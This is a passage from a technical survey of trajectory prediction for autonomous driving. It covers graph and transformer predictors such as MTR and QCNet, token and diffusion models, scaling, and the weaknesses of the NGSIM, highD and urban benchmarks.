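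Networks on graphs work by *message passing*. Each node, such as a vehicle or a piece of lane, holds a list of numbers h, and in each round it updates the list using its neighbours' lists:

hᵢ′ = φ( hᵢ , Σⱼ ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ) )

The function ψ computes a message from neighbour j to node i, and φ combines the sum of these messages with node i's current features. Training determines both functions.

In a simple example, a lorry travels at 24 m/s, followed in the same lane by a van and then a car, both at 30 m/s. Each node holds only its vehicle's speed, and messages pass only from a vehicle to the one behind it. A simple rule replaces the learned functions: each speed moves a quarter of the way towards the speed of the vehicle ahead.

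| | Lorry | Van | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| After round 1 | 24 | 28.5 | 30 |
| After round 2 | 24 | 27.4 | 29.6 |

The car's number changes only in the second round, when information about the lorry reaches it through the van. Real networks hold tens or hundreds of values per node, but the number of rounds still limits how far information travels.

*Attention* lets the network compute how much each neighbour matters. From its list of numbers, every node produces a query q, a key k and a value u. The output for node i is a weighted average of the values:

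αⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ uⱼ

The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the key of node j matches the query of node i. Suppose the product of the van's query is 1 with its own key, 2 with the lorry's and 0 with the car's. The weights are then 24%, 67% and 9%. If the values are again the speeds, the van's output is about 26 m/s, because the lorry has the largest weight.

Suppose the sensors cannot see the lorry. The weights must still add up to 1, so the van's own weight rises to 73% and the car's to 27%, and the output is 30 m/s. In the message-passing example, the van receives no message and also stays at 30 m/s. Both calculations give the same result whether the lane is clear or the lorry is unseen, as happens with an empty cell in the social pooling grid.

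### A transformer predictor from input to output

A *transformer* is a network made of repeated attention layers. *Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls transformers the dominant approach to trajectory prediction. *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presented MTR, an influential transformer that turns a scene into a forecast for one target. Models built on MTR won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025).

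1. **Input.** Each road user has 1 second of history. Every time step holds its position, size, heading, velocity and type, and a code for the time. The map consists of the 768 polylines nearest to the target, each about 10 metres long. All coordinates are relative to the target.
2. **Polyline encoding.** As in VectorNet, a small network and a max operation reduce each polyline to one list, here of 256 numbers.
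3. **Scene encoding.** Six attention layers let each polyline exchange information with its 16 nearest neighbours.
4. **Rough forecast.** A simple network predicts one path for every road user in the scene. MTR encodes these paths and adds them to the scene, so that later steps can take likely future movements into account.
5. **Intention queries.** MTR starts 64 candidate paths, each from a different *intention point*. These points are the centres of 64 clusters of endpoints in the training data, so one may lie 60 metres straight ahead and another 15 metres ahead and 12 to the left. Each gives rise to a *query*, a list of numbers that gathers information through attention.
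6. **Refinement.** In each of six decoder layers, the queries exchange information with one another and with the scene. Each predicts a path, then collects the 128 map polylines closest to that path for use in the next layer.
7. **Output.** Every query produces a probability and, for each future moment, a two-dimensional Gaussian. Together they form a mixture of 64 modes. To reduce these to the six paths that the benchmark allows, a filter keeps the most probable path, drops any other that ends within 2.5 metres of it, and repeats.

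With 512 polylines, local attention, in which each polyline attends only to nearby ones, reached an mAP of 0.339, compared with 0.328 for global attention, in which every polyline attends to every other. With 768 polylines, the model with global attention ran out of memory.

In its first step, MTR also fills the missing time steps in a track with zeros. Coordinates are relative to the target, so a position of (0, 0) would wrongly place the vehicle where the target is now. But a filled frame also gives the vehicle a length of zero, which is impossible, so the network can learn to recognise such frames if its training data contain enough of them.

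### Why only the closest path learns

The network must learn to output several possible futures, although each training example contains only one. In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that minimising the negative log-likelihood of the whole mixture often leads to *mode collapse*, in which all the modes end up as nearly the same path. The loss pulls every mode towards every recorded path that the mode could plausibly explain. Modes that start close together are pulled in almost the same way, so there is little to separate them.

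The usual remedy is the *winner-takes-all* loss, which updates only the mode w closest to the recorded path:

L = −log p_w − log f_w(Y)

This is Deo and Trivedi's loss with the closest mode in place of the labelled manoeuvre, so each mode can specialise without any labels.

Networks differ in how they choose the winner. MTR picks the query whose intention point is nearest to the true endpoint, so each query keeps its own region throughout training. The variant MTR-e2e has only six queries and picks the one whose predicted path is closest to the true path. Its minFDE was better than MTR's (1.04 metres against 1.23), but its mAP was worse (0.32 against 0.42). Knoche and colleagues later traded these two kinds of score against each other by choosing different paths from one trained network.

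Wu and colleagues show that winner-takes-all training behaves much like k-means clustering. If the spread of each Gaussian is fixed, the best path for a mode is the average of the recorded paths assigned to it. Like k-means, the method tends to split one broad group into several, which distorts the probabilities.

Suppose that 80% of drivers at a junction go straight on, at widely varying speeds, and 20% turn left at about the same speed. A network with nine modes may spread the first group over eight modes with 10% each and give the left turn a single mode with 20%. The most probable path is then a left turn, so a planner that considers only that path would prepare for the wrong manoeuvre four times in five.

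Wu and colleagues propose two corrections that need no retraining. One merges nearby paths, which in this example would restore the 80%. The other recomputes the probabilities by sharing each example among the modes in proportion to how well they explain it:

rₖ = pₖ fₖ(Y) / Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(Y)

Both gave better distance scores than simply keeping the most probable paths, in tests on several trained predictors.

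### Goals, anchors and reusable encodings

MTR's intention points are one example of a wider family of methods that start from candidate futures. In *anchor-based* decoding, the candidates are typical paths, and the network predicts a probability and a correction for each. In *goal-based* decoding, they are possible destinations. DenseTNT, for example, scores a dense set of points on the road and then predicts paths to the best ones. Too few goals leave some destinations uncovered, while many goals need a lot of memory and computation. *Direct regression* instead outputs a set of paths without starting candidates. Shi, Jiang and colleagues say that it learns slowly and favours the most common movements. The vocabulary varies more than the designs, and *CDKFormer* (2025) lists "proposals", "anchor trajectories" and "queries" as names for one underlying idea.

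Fixed candidates do not depend on the road, so MTR has a query for a left turn even where there is nowhere to turn left, and the network has to learn to give it a low probability. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) tested scene-dependent points, but only for vehicles. The reported gains of 7% and 10% in mAP were for pedestrians, even though their points stayed fixed, so the gains may come from a side effect on training.

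QCNet, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction*, produces its own anchors. Six queries with no fixed location first propose six paths, in three stages of 2 seconds each, and gather new information about the scene at each stage. A second set of queries, made from those proposals, then corrects the paths and estimates their probabilities. On Argoverse 2, the minFDE was 1.47 metres when the network proposed all 6 seconds at once, 1.40 when it used three stages, and 1.27 when it also corrected the paths. On the 3-second forecasts of Argoverse 1, the same changes reduced the minFDE only from 0.92 to 0.89 metres.

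QCNet also saves computing time. MTR expresses the whole scene relative to one target, so it must encode the scene again for each new target and whenever the target moves. QCNet gives each lane and each past vehicle state its own local coordinates. Attention then receives the distance, direction, difference in heading and time gap between two elements, none of which depends on the choice of target or the current time. With 5 seconds of history at ten steps a second, 49 of the 50 steps were already in the previous input, and QCNet reuses their encodings.

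In the densest test scene, with 190 road users, this reuse cut encoding time from 82 to 13 milliseconds. The complete forecast took 72 milliseconds in that scene and 46 in an average scene of about 40 road users, both within the 100 milliseconds between updates. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), a later predictor, produces paths differently but uses QCNet's scene encoder.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues also reported that QCNet missed some lane changes and some turns where lanes intertwined. In one case, a target stood almost still throughout the observed history and then made a U-turn that none of the six predicted paths covered. The team attributes the missed lane changes to information missing from the input, such as flashing indicators. A complete track would not have helped in those cases, because the missing information was not about position.

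### Motion tokens

MTR and QCNet mainly predict each vehicle separately. To forecast a pair with MTR, Shi, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of each car's six paths and kept the six most probable of the 36 combinations. MTR led the joint benchmark at the time, yet it missed the true outcome for 44% of pairs. Multiplying may also still predict that both cars go first, as in the earlier merge example. *QCNeXt* (2023), QCNet's successor, scores whole scenes instead of single vehicles and outperformed separate predictions even on benchmarks that evaluate each vehicle separately.

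A different solution borrows from language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. MotionLM divides movement into a fixed vocabulary of small steps, so that a token might mean "10 metres forward and 0.5 metres left in the next half second". A transformer then predicts the next token for every vehicle, given all the tokens so far:

P(a(1), …, a(T) | X) = Πₜ Πₙ P( aₙ(t) | a(1), …, a(t−1), X )

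Here aₙ(t) is the token of vehicle n at step t, and a(t) is the set of all vehicles' tokens at that step. The model chooses each vehicle's token independently within a step, but at the next step each choice depends on the tokens just chosen for the others.

In the merge example, suppose that two drivers in conflict each choose at random whether to hold their speed or ease off, and choose again every half second until their choices differ. The chance that the conflict remains is 50% after the first choice and about 6% after four choices, or 2 seconds. The network can learn this kind of mutual adjustment from recordings without any rule about merging.

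Each run produces one future for the whole scene, so the system needs many runs to estimate probabilities. If the van stays behind the lorry in 45 of 64 runs, the forecast gives that outcome a probability of about 70%. The system can compute the runs in parallel, but it must compute the steps within each run in order, so an 8-second forecast with two tokens a second needs 16 passes. A poor token early on also affects everything after it, as in Social LSTM. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes SMART, a token model from 2024 that keeps the delay low by not encoding past observations again at every step.

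### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* produces a whole path at once and improves it over several steps. During training, researchers take a recorded path y and add random noise in stages:

yₛ = √āₛ · y + √(1 − āₛ) · ε

The noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution, and āₛ falls from nearly 1 at the first stage to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the path remains. A network learns to estimate ε from the noisy path, the stage and an encoding of the scene. To forecast, the system starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the estimated noise until a smooth path is left. Different starting noise leads to a different path.

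A diffusion model can predict the paths of all vehicles jointly by treating them as one large array and removing the noise from all of them together. If two partly denoised paths collide at a merge, the next denoising step can shift either path at any point, whereas a model that generates paths token by token cannot revise the steps it has already generated.

Diffusion models are slow because every step is a full pass through the network. Wang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Collaborative-Distilled Diffusion Models (CDDM) for Accelerated and Lightweight Trajectory Prediction*, reduced the time by *distillation*, which means training a smaller network to reproduce the output of a larger one. They did this in rounds, and each new network had fewer parameters and half as many steps. The final version had 231,000 parameters, took four steps and ran in 9 milliseconds, 31 times faster than the original.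 The original must therefore have taken about 280 milliseconds, nearly three times the 100 milliseconds between updates at ten a second. On pedestrian data, the small model kept about 96% of the original's accuracy.

Diffusion models also give no direct probability for a path, and a planner needs one. Wu and colleagues make this objection to sampling methods in general. Zhou, Wang and colleagues add that random variation between runs is undesirable in safety-critical systems.

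*SinD 2.0* (2026) introduces a dataset filmed by drones over junctions with traffic lights, and compares QCNet with a diffusion predictor. QCNet was more accurate on this dataset and on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, the diffusion model's single best prediction was closer to the truth, but its set of ten paths was worse than QCNet's and missed more often. The test was uneven, because QCNet received 50 frames of history and a vector map, while the diffusion model received 31 frames and only local context.

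### What more data and larger networks add

Language models improve fairly predictably as their size and training data grow, and several groups have looked for the same pattern in driving models. Xu and colleagues review DriveGPT, a 2024 project that trained token models on billions of driving frames and varied both model size and the amount of data. They report strong gains from training at this scale.

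Results from smaller models suggest that the amount of training data matters more than model size. When Shi, Jiang and colleagues trained MTR on all 487,000 scenes in Waymo's training set instead of a fifth of them, its minFDE improved from 1.37 to 1.23 metres and its mAP from 0.34 to 0.42. Enlarging QCNet from 5 to 10 million parameters, also with the full training set, improved its minFDE only from 1.11 to 1.08 metres.

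A larger network can increase prediction error when training data are scarce. When Gao and colleagues doubled the width of part of VectorNet, its error rose from 3.67 to 3.93 metres on Argoverse 1, which has 211,000 training examples, but did not change on their own dataset of 2.2 million examples.

A model must also be small enough to run on the car's computer. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 project, Scaling-ED, that combined many models into an accurate *ensemble* and then trained one compact model to imitate it. The heavy computation took place before deployment, and the compact model kept much of the ensemble's benefit.

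### Pretrained language models

Token models work like language models but learn only from driving data. Other researchers use language models already trained on text, hoping that general knowledge will help in rare situations. A network trained on tracks can't learn about school buses or funeral processions unless the recordings contain enough of them. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches: converting paths into words or tokens, combining camera images with text, and making the model reason through traffic rules before it forecasts.

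LMTraj, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues review, treats prediction as a question-and-answer task. It writes past positions into a prompt and uses a tokenizer designed for decimal numbers. Traj-LLM instead feeds encoded scenes into GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It adjusts some of GPT-2's weights and adds a component that estimates which lane a vehicle will take. Traj-LLM performed well even with little training data.

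In 2024, Munir and colleagues tested GPT-2 and several language models with 7 billion parameters. According to Xu and colleagues, these models inferred drivers' intentions well but predicted exact positions poorly. The tested models are far weaker than current ones, so their errors are limited evidence of what a language model could do now.

Speed is a more lasting problem. A model with 7 billion parameters is about a thousand times the size of QCNet. Writing out a 6-second path as text, with ten positions a second and four tokens per coordinate, takes roughly 500 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one path for one vehicle would take 5 seconds, nearly as long as the period it covers. QCNet forecasts six paths for each of 40 road users in 46 milliseconds. Dai and colleagues list the large models' delay among the main obstacles, along with scarce data and uncertain robustness on real roads. They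 suggest distilling large models into small ones that can run in the car.

### Prediction inside deployed systems

Companies' descriptions of their systems suggest that they still forecast the movements of other road users as they move towards end-to-end training, though not always with a separate program. In both its 2025 and 2026 accounts, described earlier, Waymo includes such forecasts among the outputs of its large model.

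Other companies divide the work differently. Abdel Madjid and colleagues, drawing on the companies' websites, describe Tesla's predictor as part of an end-to-end network that works from camera images. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, detects objects and forecasts their paths in one step, with built-in constraints that keep the forecasts in line with driving rules. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Waymo's system as a series of independently tested modules, which fits poorly with Waymo's own account of a single model. They caution that it is hard to know which algorithms the companies use on the road.

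When observations are missing, a separate predictor receives a track with gaps. A network that works from camera images may still have other evidence, such as a van's roof visible above a car or the flashing indicator missing from QCNet's input. But if it forecasts directly from images without an explicit track, engineers have no list of missing time steps to check.

### The families compared

Zhou, Qi and colleagues report that existing predictors lose accuracy when the history is shorter than in training. The last column of the table lists what each design assumes about the history. The speeds come from different computers and tasks, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

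| Family | Input | Interaction between vehicles | Output | Speed | Complete history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical models and Kalman filters | Target's position and velocity | None, or the vehicle ahead | One path, sometimes with uncertainty | Negligible computation | Not needed; the filter skips missing measurements |
| Recurrent networks with social pooling | Tracks placed in a grid | Pooled summaries of neighbours | One path or a few manoeuvres | Small network, one future step at a time | Expects regular time steps; an unseen vehicle looks like an empty cell |
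| Images with convolutional networks | Drawings of the map and vehicles | Whatever falls within the filters' range | One or several paths | About 10 billion operations, shared by all targets | Expects a fixed number of frames; an unseen vehicle looks like empty road |
| Vector and graph networks | Polylines or lane graphs | Message passing or attention | One or several paths | 0.04 billion operations per target (VectorNet) | An unseen vehicle has no node and sends no message |
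| Transformers with queries | Polylines | Attention over the scene | Usually six paths with probabilities | 46 ms for 40 road users (QCNet) | Expects a fixed window; MTR fills gaps with zeros |
| Token models | Polylines and past movements | Each step depends on every vehicle's earlier steps | Sampled futures for the whole scene | One pass per future step | Expects movements at regular intervals |
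| Diffusion models | Encoded scene and random noise | Paths can change together at each step | Sampled paths without probabilities | 9 ms after distillation, about 280 ms before | Depends on the scene encoder |
| Pretrained language models | Text, sometimes with images | Inferred from the description | Text, tokens or paths | Seconds per path if written as text | A prompt can mention a gap, but the model must infer its effect |

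## Tests on recorded traffic: NGSIM, highD and the urban benchmarks

Most comparisons between these families are open-loop tests on recorded traffic, and what they can reveal depends partly on where the sensors were. Motorway recordings mostly come from cameras high above the road, while city recordings mostly come from sensors on a moving car.

### Motorways filmed from above

The best-known motorway tracks come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that collected data for developers of traffic simulators. In April 2005, its researchers filmed eastbound Interstate 80 in Emeryville, near San Francisco. Seven synchronised cameras on the roof of a 30-storey building covered 500 metres of road with six lanes and an on-ramp (Federal Highway Administration, *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset*, 2006). That June, the team filmed 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles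 with eight cameras (Federal Highway Administration, *US Highway 101 Dataset*, 2007).

Software then extracted each vehicle's position ten times a second. Each site supplied 45 minutes of data, from the build-up of congestion to the full rush hour. The part of NGSIM that most predictors use therefore covers an hour and a half of slow, dense traffic on two Californian roads.

highD, which followed in 2018, contains German motorway traffic filmed by a hovering drone. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which presents a newer system of roadside cameras, lists highD at 16.5 hours, 110,500 vehicles and 420 metres of road. The drone's camera took 25 images a second, and the dataset's creators put the typical position error below 10 centimetres. A camera that looks straight down also avoids a distortion that affects cameras on buildings. Software projects their slanted view onto a flat road, so the roof of a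 tall lorry lands further away than its wheels.

A car at 30 metres per second crosses highD's 420-metre stretch of road in 14 seconds, which is long enough for one test example but too short to show a whole overtaking manoeuvre.

### Three seconds of history, five of forecast

Deo and Trivedi set the usual protocol in their 2018 paper on convolutional social pooling. They cut the NGSIM tracks into 8-second pieces and kept every other position, which left five per second. The network received the first 3 seconds (15 positions) and forecast the next 5 (25 positions). They reported the RMSE at each full second of the forecast.

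The table gives that score in metres. The first three rows are Deo and Trivedi's results. The others come from *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026), which compares its network, CiT, with earlier ones. Of the earlier networks, BAT (2024) estimates how each driver usually behaves, and C2F-TP (2025) starts from a rough forecast and refines it by removing noise, much as a diffusion model does. PiP (2020) and CiT both receive the ego vehicle's future path as an extra input.

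| Predictor | NGSIM, 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | highD, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 4.78 | 6.68 | – |
| LSTM with the target's own track only | 0.68 | 1.65 | 2.91 | 4.46 | 6.27 | – |
| Convolutional social pooling, original figures | 0.61 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 3.10 | 4.37 | – |
| Convolutional social pooling, later figures | 0.58 | 1.27 | 2.11 | 3.19 | 4.53 | 3.31 |
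| PiP | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.94 | 2.88 | 4.04 | 2.63 |
| BAT | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.54 | 2.52 | 3.62 | – |
| C2F-TP | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 2.44 | 3.45 | 2.60 |
| CiT without the ego vehicle's future | 0.51 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 2.69 | 3.83 | 3.42 |
| CiT | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 2.36 | 3.23 | 2.43 |

The error at 5 seconds has halved since the constant-velocity baseline and fallen by about a quarter since convolutional social pooling. However, in its tests CiT (last row) received the path that the ego vehicle actually drove, thinned to one position a second.

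The ego vehicle in these recordings is an ordinary car whose driver reacted to the traffic, so its future motion can reveal what the network is supposed to predict. If the target cut in and the ego driver braked, the input includes that braking. A self-driving car knows its own plan and could reasonably use it as input, but a plan made before the cut-in would not contain this information. Without the ego vehicle's future motion as input, CiT had an error of 3.83 metres at 5 seconds, worse than both BAT and C2F-TP, although this version also lacked some of the full network's other components.

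### Why the scores rarely compare

Convolutional social pooling has two rows in the table because sources report different scores for it. The two scores differ by 16 centimetres at 5 seconds, nearly as much as the 17 centimetres between BAT and C2F-TP.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers divide the data. Deo and Trivedi held back a quarter of the vehicles in each 15-minute period for testing, while the CiT tests used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Holding back individual vehicles makes the test easier, because the test vehicles drove on the same road at the same time as the training vehicles. If a wave of braking passes through a lane, the network may train on the cars in front of and behind the one it must predict. Holding back whole recordings would prevent this.

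Other papers change the task. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 seconds of history to forecast 3 seconds on highD. It predicts only movement along the lane, for five consecutive vehicles at once, and for NGSIM it reports the error in speed (1.3 metres per second on both roads), so its results don't fit into the table.

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) reports highD errors for only 1 to 4 seconds ahead. Compared with GRIP++, an older network, its error is 53% lower at 1 second, 1% higher at 2 seconds, 11% lower at 3 and 30% lower at 4. Such uneven gains suggest that the results reflect more than forecasting skill, perhaps also differences in how each team prepared the data.

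Percentage improvements also depend on which networks a model is compared with. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minds on the Move*, report that their transformer beats earlier networks by 12.0% on NGSIM and 28.2% on highD for forecasts beyond 2 seconds. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* reports improvements of 4% and 7%, averaged over all five seconds. These figures cannot show which of the two networks is better.

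Liao and colleagues also found that their network still performed well when they trained it on a quarter of the data. The network's design may be efficient, or the examples may repeat each other. A car recorded for a minute in slow traffic on Interstate 80 can supply about 520 examples of 8 seconds, each starting a tenth of a second after the last, so the data contain far fewer distinct situations than examples.

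### Errors in the NGSIM positions

The RMSE is measured against recorded positions, which in NGSIM are often wrong. Vincenzo Punzo and Marcello Montanino examined the first 15 minutes of the Interstate 80 data. *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014) reports that 7% of the recorded accelerations were below −5 m/s² and another 13% were above 3 m/s², both of which are rare in ordinary driving. For 7% of vehicles, the smallest recorded gap to the vehicle ahead was negative, meaning the two would have overlapped.

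Montanino and Punzo rebuilt the tracks by removing impossible values, smoothing out noise, filling the resulting gaps with movements that a car could make without hitting its neighbours, and then smoothing the result again. The differences between the original and rebuilt positions had a standard deviation of 0.52 metres. These differences were correlated over time, so a position that was too far forward tended to stay too far forward for a while.

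Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, went further and concluded that no cleaning of the published tracks could repair them. They later returned to the original video in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022). They took a single column of pixels along the middle of a lane from every frame and placed the columns side by side, so that each vehicle appeared as a sloping stripe. They then shifted each column by the distance the vehicle had travelled according to its track, which would flatten the stripe if the track was correct. One lorry's stripe wobbled, and the lorry's recorded position was off by between −1.2 and +7.3 metres within an 80-metre stretch.

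The joins between cameras were part of the cause. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found that almost all neighbouring views on Interstate 80 overlapped by a few pixels, each covering about 15 centimetres of road. The NGSIM team had believed that each view began exactly where the last one ended. In the data, a vehicle crossing a join therefore covered the same short strip twice, and its recorded speed jumped. Image scale also differed by up to 5% between neighbouring cameras.

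If an overlap between camera views adds 0.75 metres to a vehicle's recorded path and the tracking software spreads this over one second, the vehicle appears to travel 0.75 m/s too fast. A constant-velocity forecast made during that second is 3.75 metres too far ahead after 5 seconds, even if the driver keeps a constant speed. Each camera covered about 70 metres on average, so a car travelling at 15 m/s crosses a join between views during almost every 5-second forecast.

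The effect of tracking errors on scores depends on the horizon. Only changes in the error matter, because an error that stays constant for the whole 8 seconds shifts the history and the recorded future equally. If those changes were about as large as the 0.52 metres that Montanino and Punzo found, removing them would improve CiT's RMSE at 5 seconds from 3.23 to about 3.19 metres. But at 1 second, 0.52 metres is more than CiT's RMSE of 0.43 and more than twice BAT's 0.23. Such low scores are possible only because much of the tracking error persists from one second to the next. The remaining error probably comes from both drivers' behaviour and regular patterns in the tracking software's output, and a network can reduce its RMSE by a few centimetres by learning those patterns.

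RMSE squares each error, so rare large errors count for more. If one target in a hundred jumped by 7 metres between the history and the first second of the forecast, those jumps alone would give an RMSE of 0.7 metres. At least one network has scored 0.43 metres, so jumps of that size must be rarer than one in a hundred.

highD has much smaller position errors, which may partly explain its lower scores. In the later figures for convolutional social pooling, the error at 1 second is 0.24 metres on highD and 0.58 on NGSIM. German motorway traffic is also steadier than a Californian rush hour, so these results can't separate the two causes.

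### Most drivers stay in their lane

Average results on motorway recordings mostly reflect drivers who keep their lane and hold a fairly steady speed. The highD dataset contains about 5,600 complete lane changes among its 110,500 vehicles, roughly one for every 20.

Suppose a network has an RMSE of 3.20 metres at 5 seconds for drivers who stay in lane, nearly all of it from misjudging speed. Let one test example in 20 be a lane change, and let the network miss every one of them, which adds a sideways error of 3.5 metres each time. Its overall RMSE is then

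√(3.20² + 0.05 × 3.5²) = 3.29 metres

A network that never predicts a lane change thus adds only 9 centimetres to its error, less than half the gap between C2F-TP and CiT. But a self-driving car in the overtaking lane mainly needs to predict whether the van will pull out.

The experiments on CiT's components show that, in steady traffic, information about neighbouring vehicles can improve predictions while barely changing the RMSE. On NGSIM, adding the neighbouring vehicles to a network that had only the target's own track cut the RMSE at 5 seconds from 5.44 to 3.83 metres. On highD, the same change cut it only from 3.43 to 3.42 metres, but the negative log-likelihood improved from 5.59 to 4.96, so the predicted probabilities fitted the recorded positions better.

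Some teams therefore score lane changes separately. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* reports results for each class of manoeuvre at several times before the lane change. These results are more useful for safety than a small improvement in RMSE.

Low average error on ordinary traffic also does not guarantee accuracy in rare events. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests predictors in scenes where drivers meet an emergency vehicle. At 5 seconds, constant velocity had an RMSE of 5.56 metres, convolutional social pooling 8.47 and BAT 14.75. On NGSIM, BAT had the lowest error of the three and constant velocity the highest.

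### A view that no car has

NGSIM and highD were recorded from above, so they include complete tracks of vehicles that a self-driving car could not see, such as a van hidden behind a lorry. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, a survey by Mozaffari and colleagues lists this assumption of full visibility among the field's unsolved problems. Some researchers delete parts of the NGSIM tracks to imitate what a car would miss.

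NGSIM's tracks are not quite complete either, because the original team kept only vehicles that both entered and left the filmed stretch during the recording. When Coifman and Li tracked every vehicle in the first 15 minutes of the Interstate 80 recording, they found 472 in addition to the original 2,034. These were already on the stretch when the recording started or still there when it stopped.

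As a result, in the first minute of the data, the first vehicle to enter a lane seems to have an empty road ahead, although its driver was following someone. If it brakes for that missing car, the test counts the failure to predict the braking as an ordinary forecasting error. The affected examples are probably a small part of the total, but they show that a missing observation can go unnoticed even in a recording from above.

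### City streets recorded from a car

The main urban datasets come from cars fitted with cameras and lidar. All four in the table below include lane maps, which NGSIM and highD predictors rarely use. Each benchmark's organisers decide which road users a predictor must forecast, and they withhold the true futures of the test set. Teams upload their forecasts and receive a score.

| Dataset | Places | Size | History and forecast | Positions a second | Main scores |
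|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 (2019) | Miami and Pittsburgh | 324,557 scenes of 5 s | 2 s and 3 s | 10 | minFDE and miss rate, six paths |
| nuScenes (2020) | Boston and Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | up to 2 s and 6 s | 2 | minADE and miss rate, five or ten paths |
| Waymo Open Motion (2021) | Six US cities | over 100,000 scenes of 20 s | 1 s and 8 s | 10 | soft mAP, six paths |
| Argoverse 2 (2021) | Six US cities | 250,000 scenes of 11 s | 5 s and 6 s | 10 | brier-minFDE, six paths |

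Scores from different datasets are not comparable, because the prediction horizons differ and some benchmarks allow more guesses. They are not comparable with the scores in the motorway table either, because RMSE on NGSIM is normally calculated from one predicted path per target, while minFDE is calculated from the closest of six.

To limit uneventful traffic, both Argoverse teams searched their logs for turns, lane changes and busy junctions, and Waymo's team looked for road users whose paths affected each other. nuScenes labels its driving more broadly and has many slow or waiting cars. Bouzidi and colleagues note that most scenes in many driving datasets are still trivial, with vehicles parked or moving at constant speed. For their own tests, they removed targets that a Kalman filter could predict easily. Selecting harder scenes makes a score more informative about difficult moments, but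 the score no longer estimates the average error on an ordinary drive.

Datasets recorded from a car can omit road users that were hidden from its sensors. If a hidden cyclist makes the target vehicle brake, the cyclist is missing from both the predictor's input and the rest of the dataset. The predictor has no evidence of the cyclist, and its error looks the same as one that a better network could have avoided. It is therefore impossible to tell from the recording how many errors are caused by hidden road users.

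The labels are also cleaner than a car's live observations. Waymo's tracks come from software that processed each recording after the drive, so it could use later sensor data to correct earlier positions. A van that disappears for a second may have a smooth track in the dataset, but a predictor on the road needs that track before the van reappears. Argoverse 2 requires its targets to have complete tracks for all 11 seconds. Zhou and colleagues describe the standard-length histories in such tests as idealised, and list vehicles that have just entered sensor range among the common cases the tests leave out.

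### Crowded leaderboards

The top entries in the public rankings for these benchmarks are now very close. In 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues found that less than 15 centimetres separated the top 100 entries for Argoverse 2, and 8 centimetres separated the top 20 for Waymo. The average gap between neighbouring Argoverse 2 entries was therefore at most about 1.5 millimetres.

In earlier results, QCNet's minFDE on Argoverse 2 improved by 13 centimetres when a second set of queries corrected its first forecasts, so a single design step can change the score by nearly the whole 15-centimetre range. Knoche and colleagues changed their network's minFDE on Waymo's data by 30 centimetres just by choosing a different six of its possible paths to report.

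Chance plays a part as well. The Argoverse 2 test set has about 25,000 scenes. If errors typically vary by 1.5 metres from scene to scene, the average over the test set has a standard error of

1.5 / √25,000 ≈ 0.009 metres

or about a centimetre. The uncertainty in the difference between two entries is smaller, because both face the same scenes and tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, a lead of a few millimetres would probably not survive a new sample of traffic, while a lead of 10 centimetres would.

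Bouzidi and colleagues argue that the competition has encouraged larger and larger networks for diminishing gains, and that the leading entries already predict positions far more accurately than people typically can. However, a human driver mostly needs to notice that a van might pull out, and does not need to know where it will be in 6 seconds to within a metre.

The tight rankings do not mean that the problem is solved. QCNet's minFDE of 1.27 metres on Argoverse 2 is an average over all targets, so for a few of them every predicted path could have been wrong by 10 metres. Because there would be so few of these targets, better predictions for them would barely change the average, just as lane changes hardly affect the RMSE on highD.

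### Should a score cover each vehicle or the whole scene?

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Weng and colleagues for the criticism that the usual distance scores fail to capture how road users interact.

Suppose a network predicts two possible scenes for the earlier example of two cars reaching a merge at the same moment. In the first, neither car gives way and they collide, and in the second, both give way. In reality, car A goes first and car B gives way. For each car, the endpoints for going first and giving way are 15 metres apart.

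Suppose a network predicts two scenes for cars A and B, one in which they collide and one in which both give way. In reality, A goes and B gives way. A marginal score can take A's path from the first scene and B's from the second, so the minFDE is zero even though neither scene matches what the drivers did. A joint score must take both paths from the same scene. In either scene, one car's path is exactly right and the other's is 15 metres off, for an average error of 7.5 metres. A planner relying on these two scenes would prepare only for a crash or a standstill.

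The main objection to joint scores is that they become harder to satisfy as vehicles are added, even when the vehicles do not interact. If five cars at separate junctions each independently turn left or go straight with equal probability, there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations, and six predicted scenes can cover only 19% of them. A network that predicted the probabilities perfectly would still miss the exact outcome about four times in five. Under a marginal score, it would need only two paths per car.

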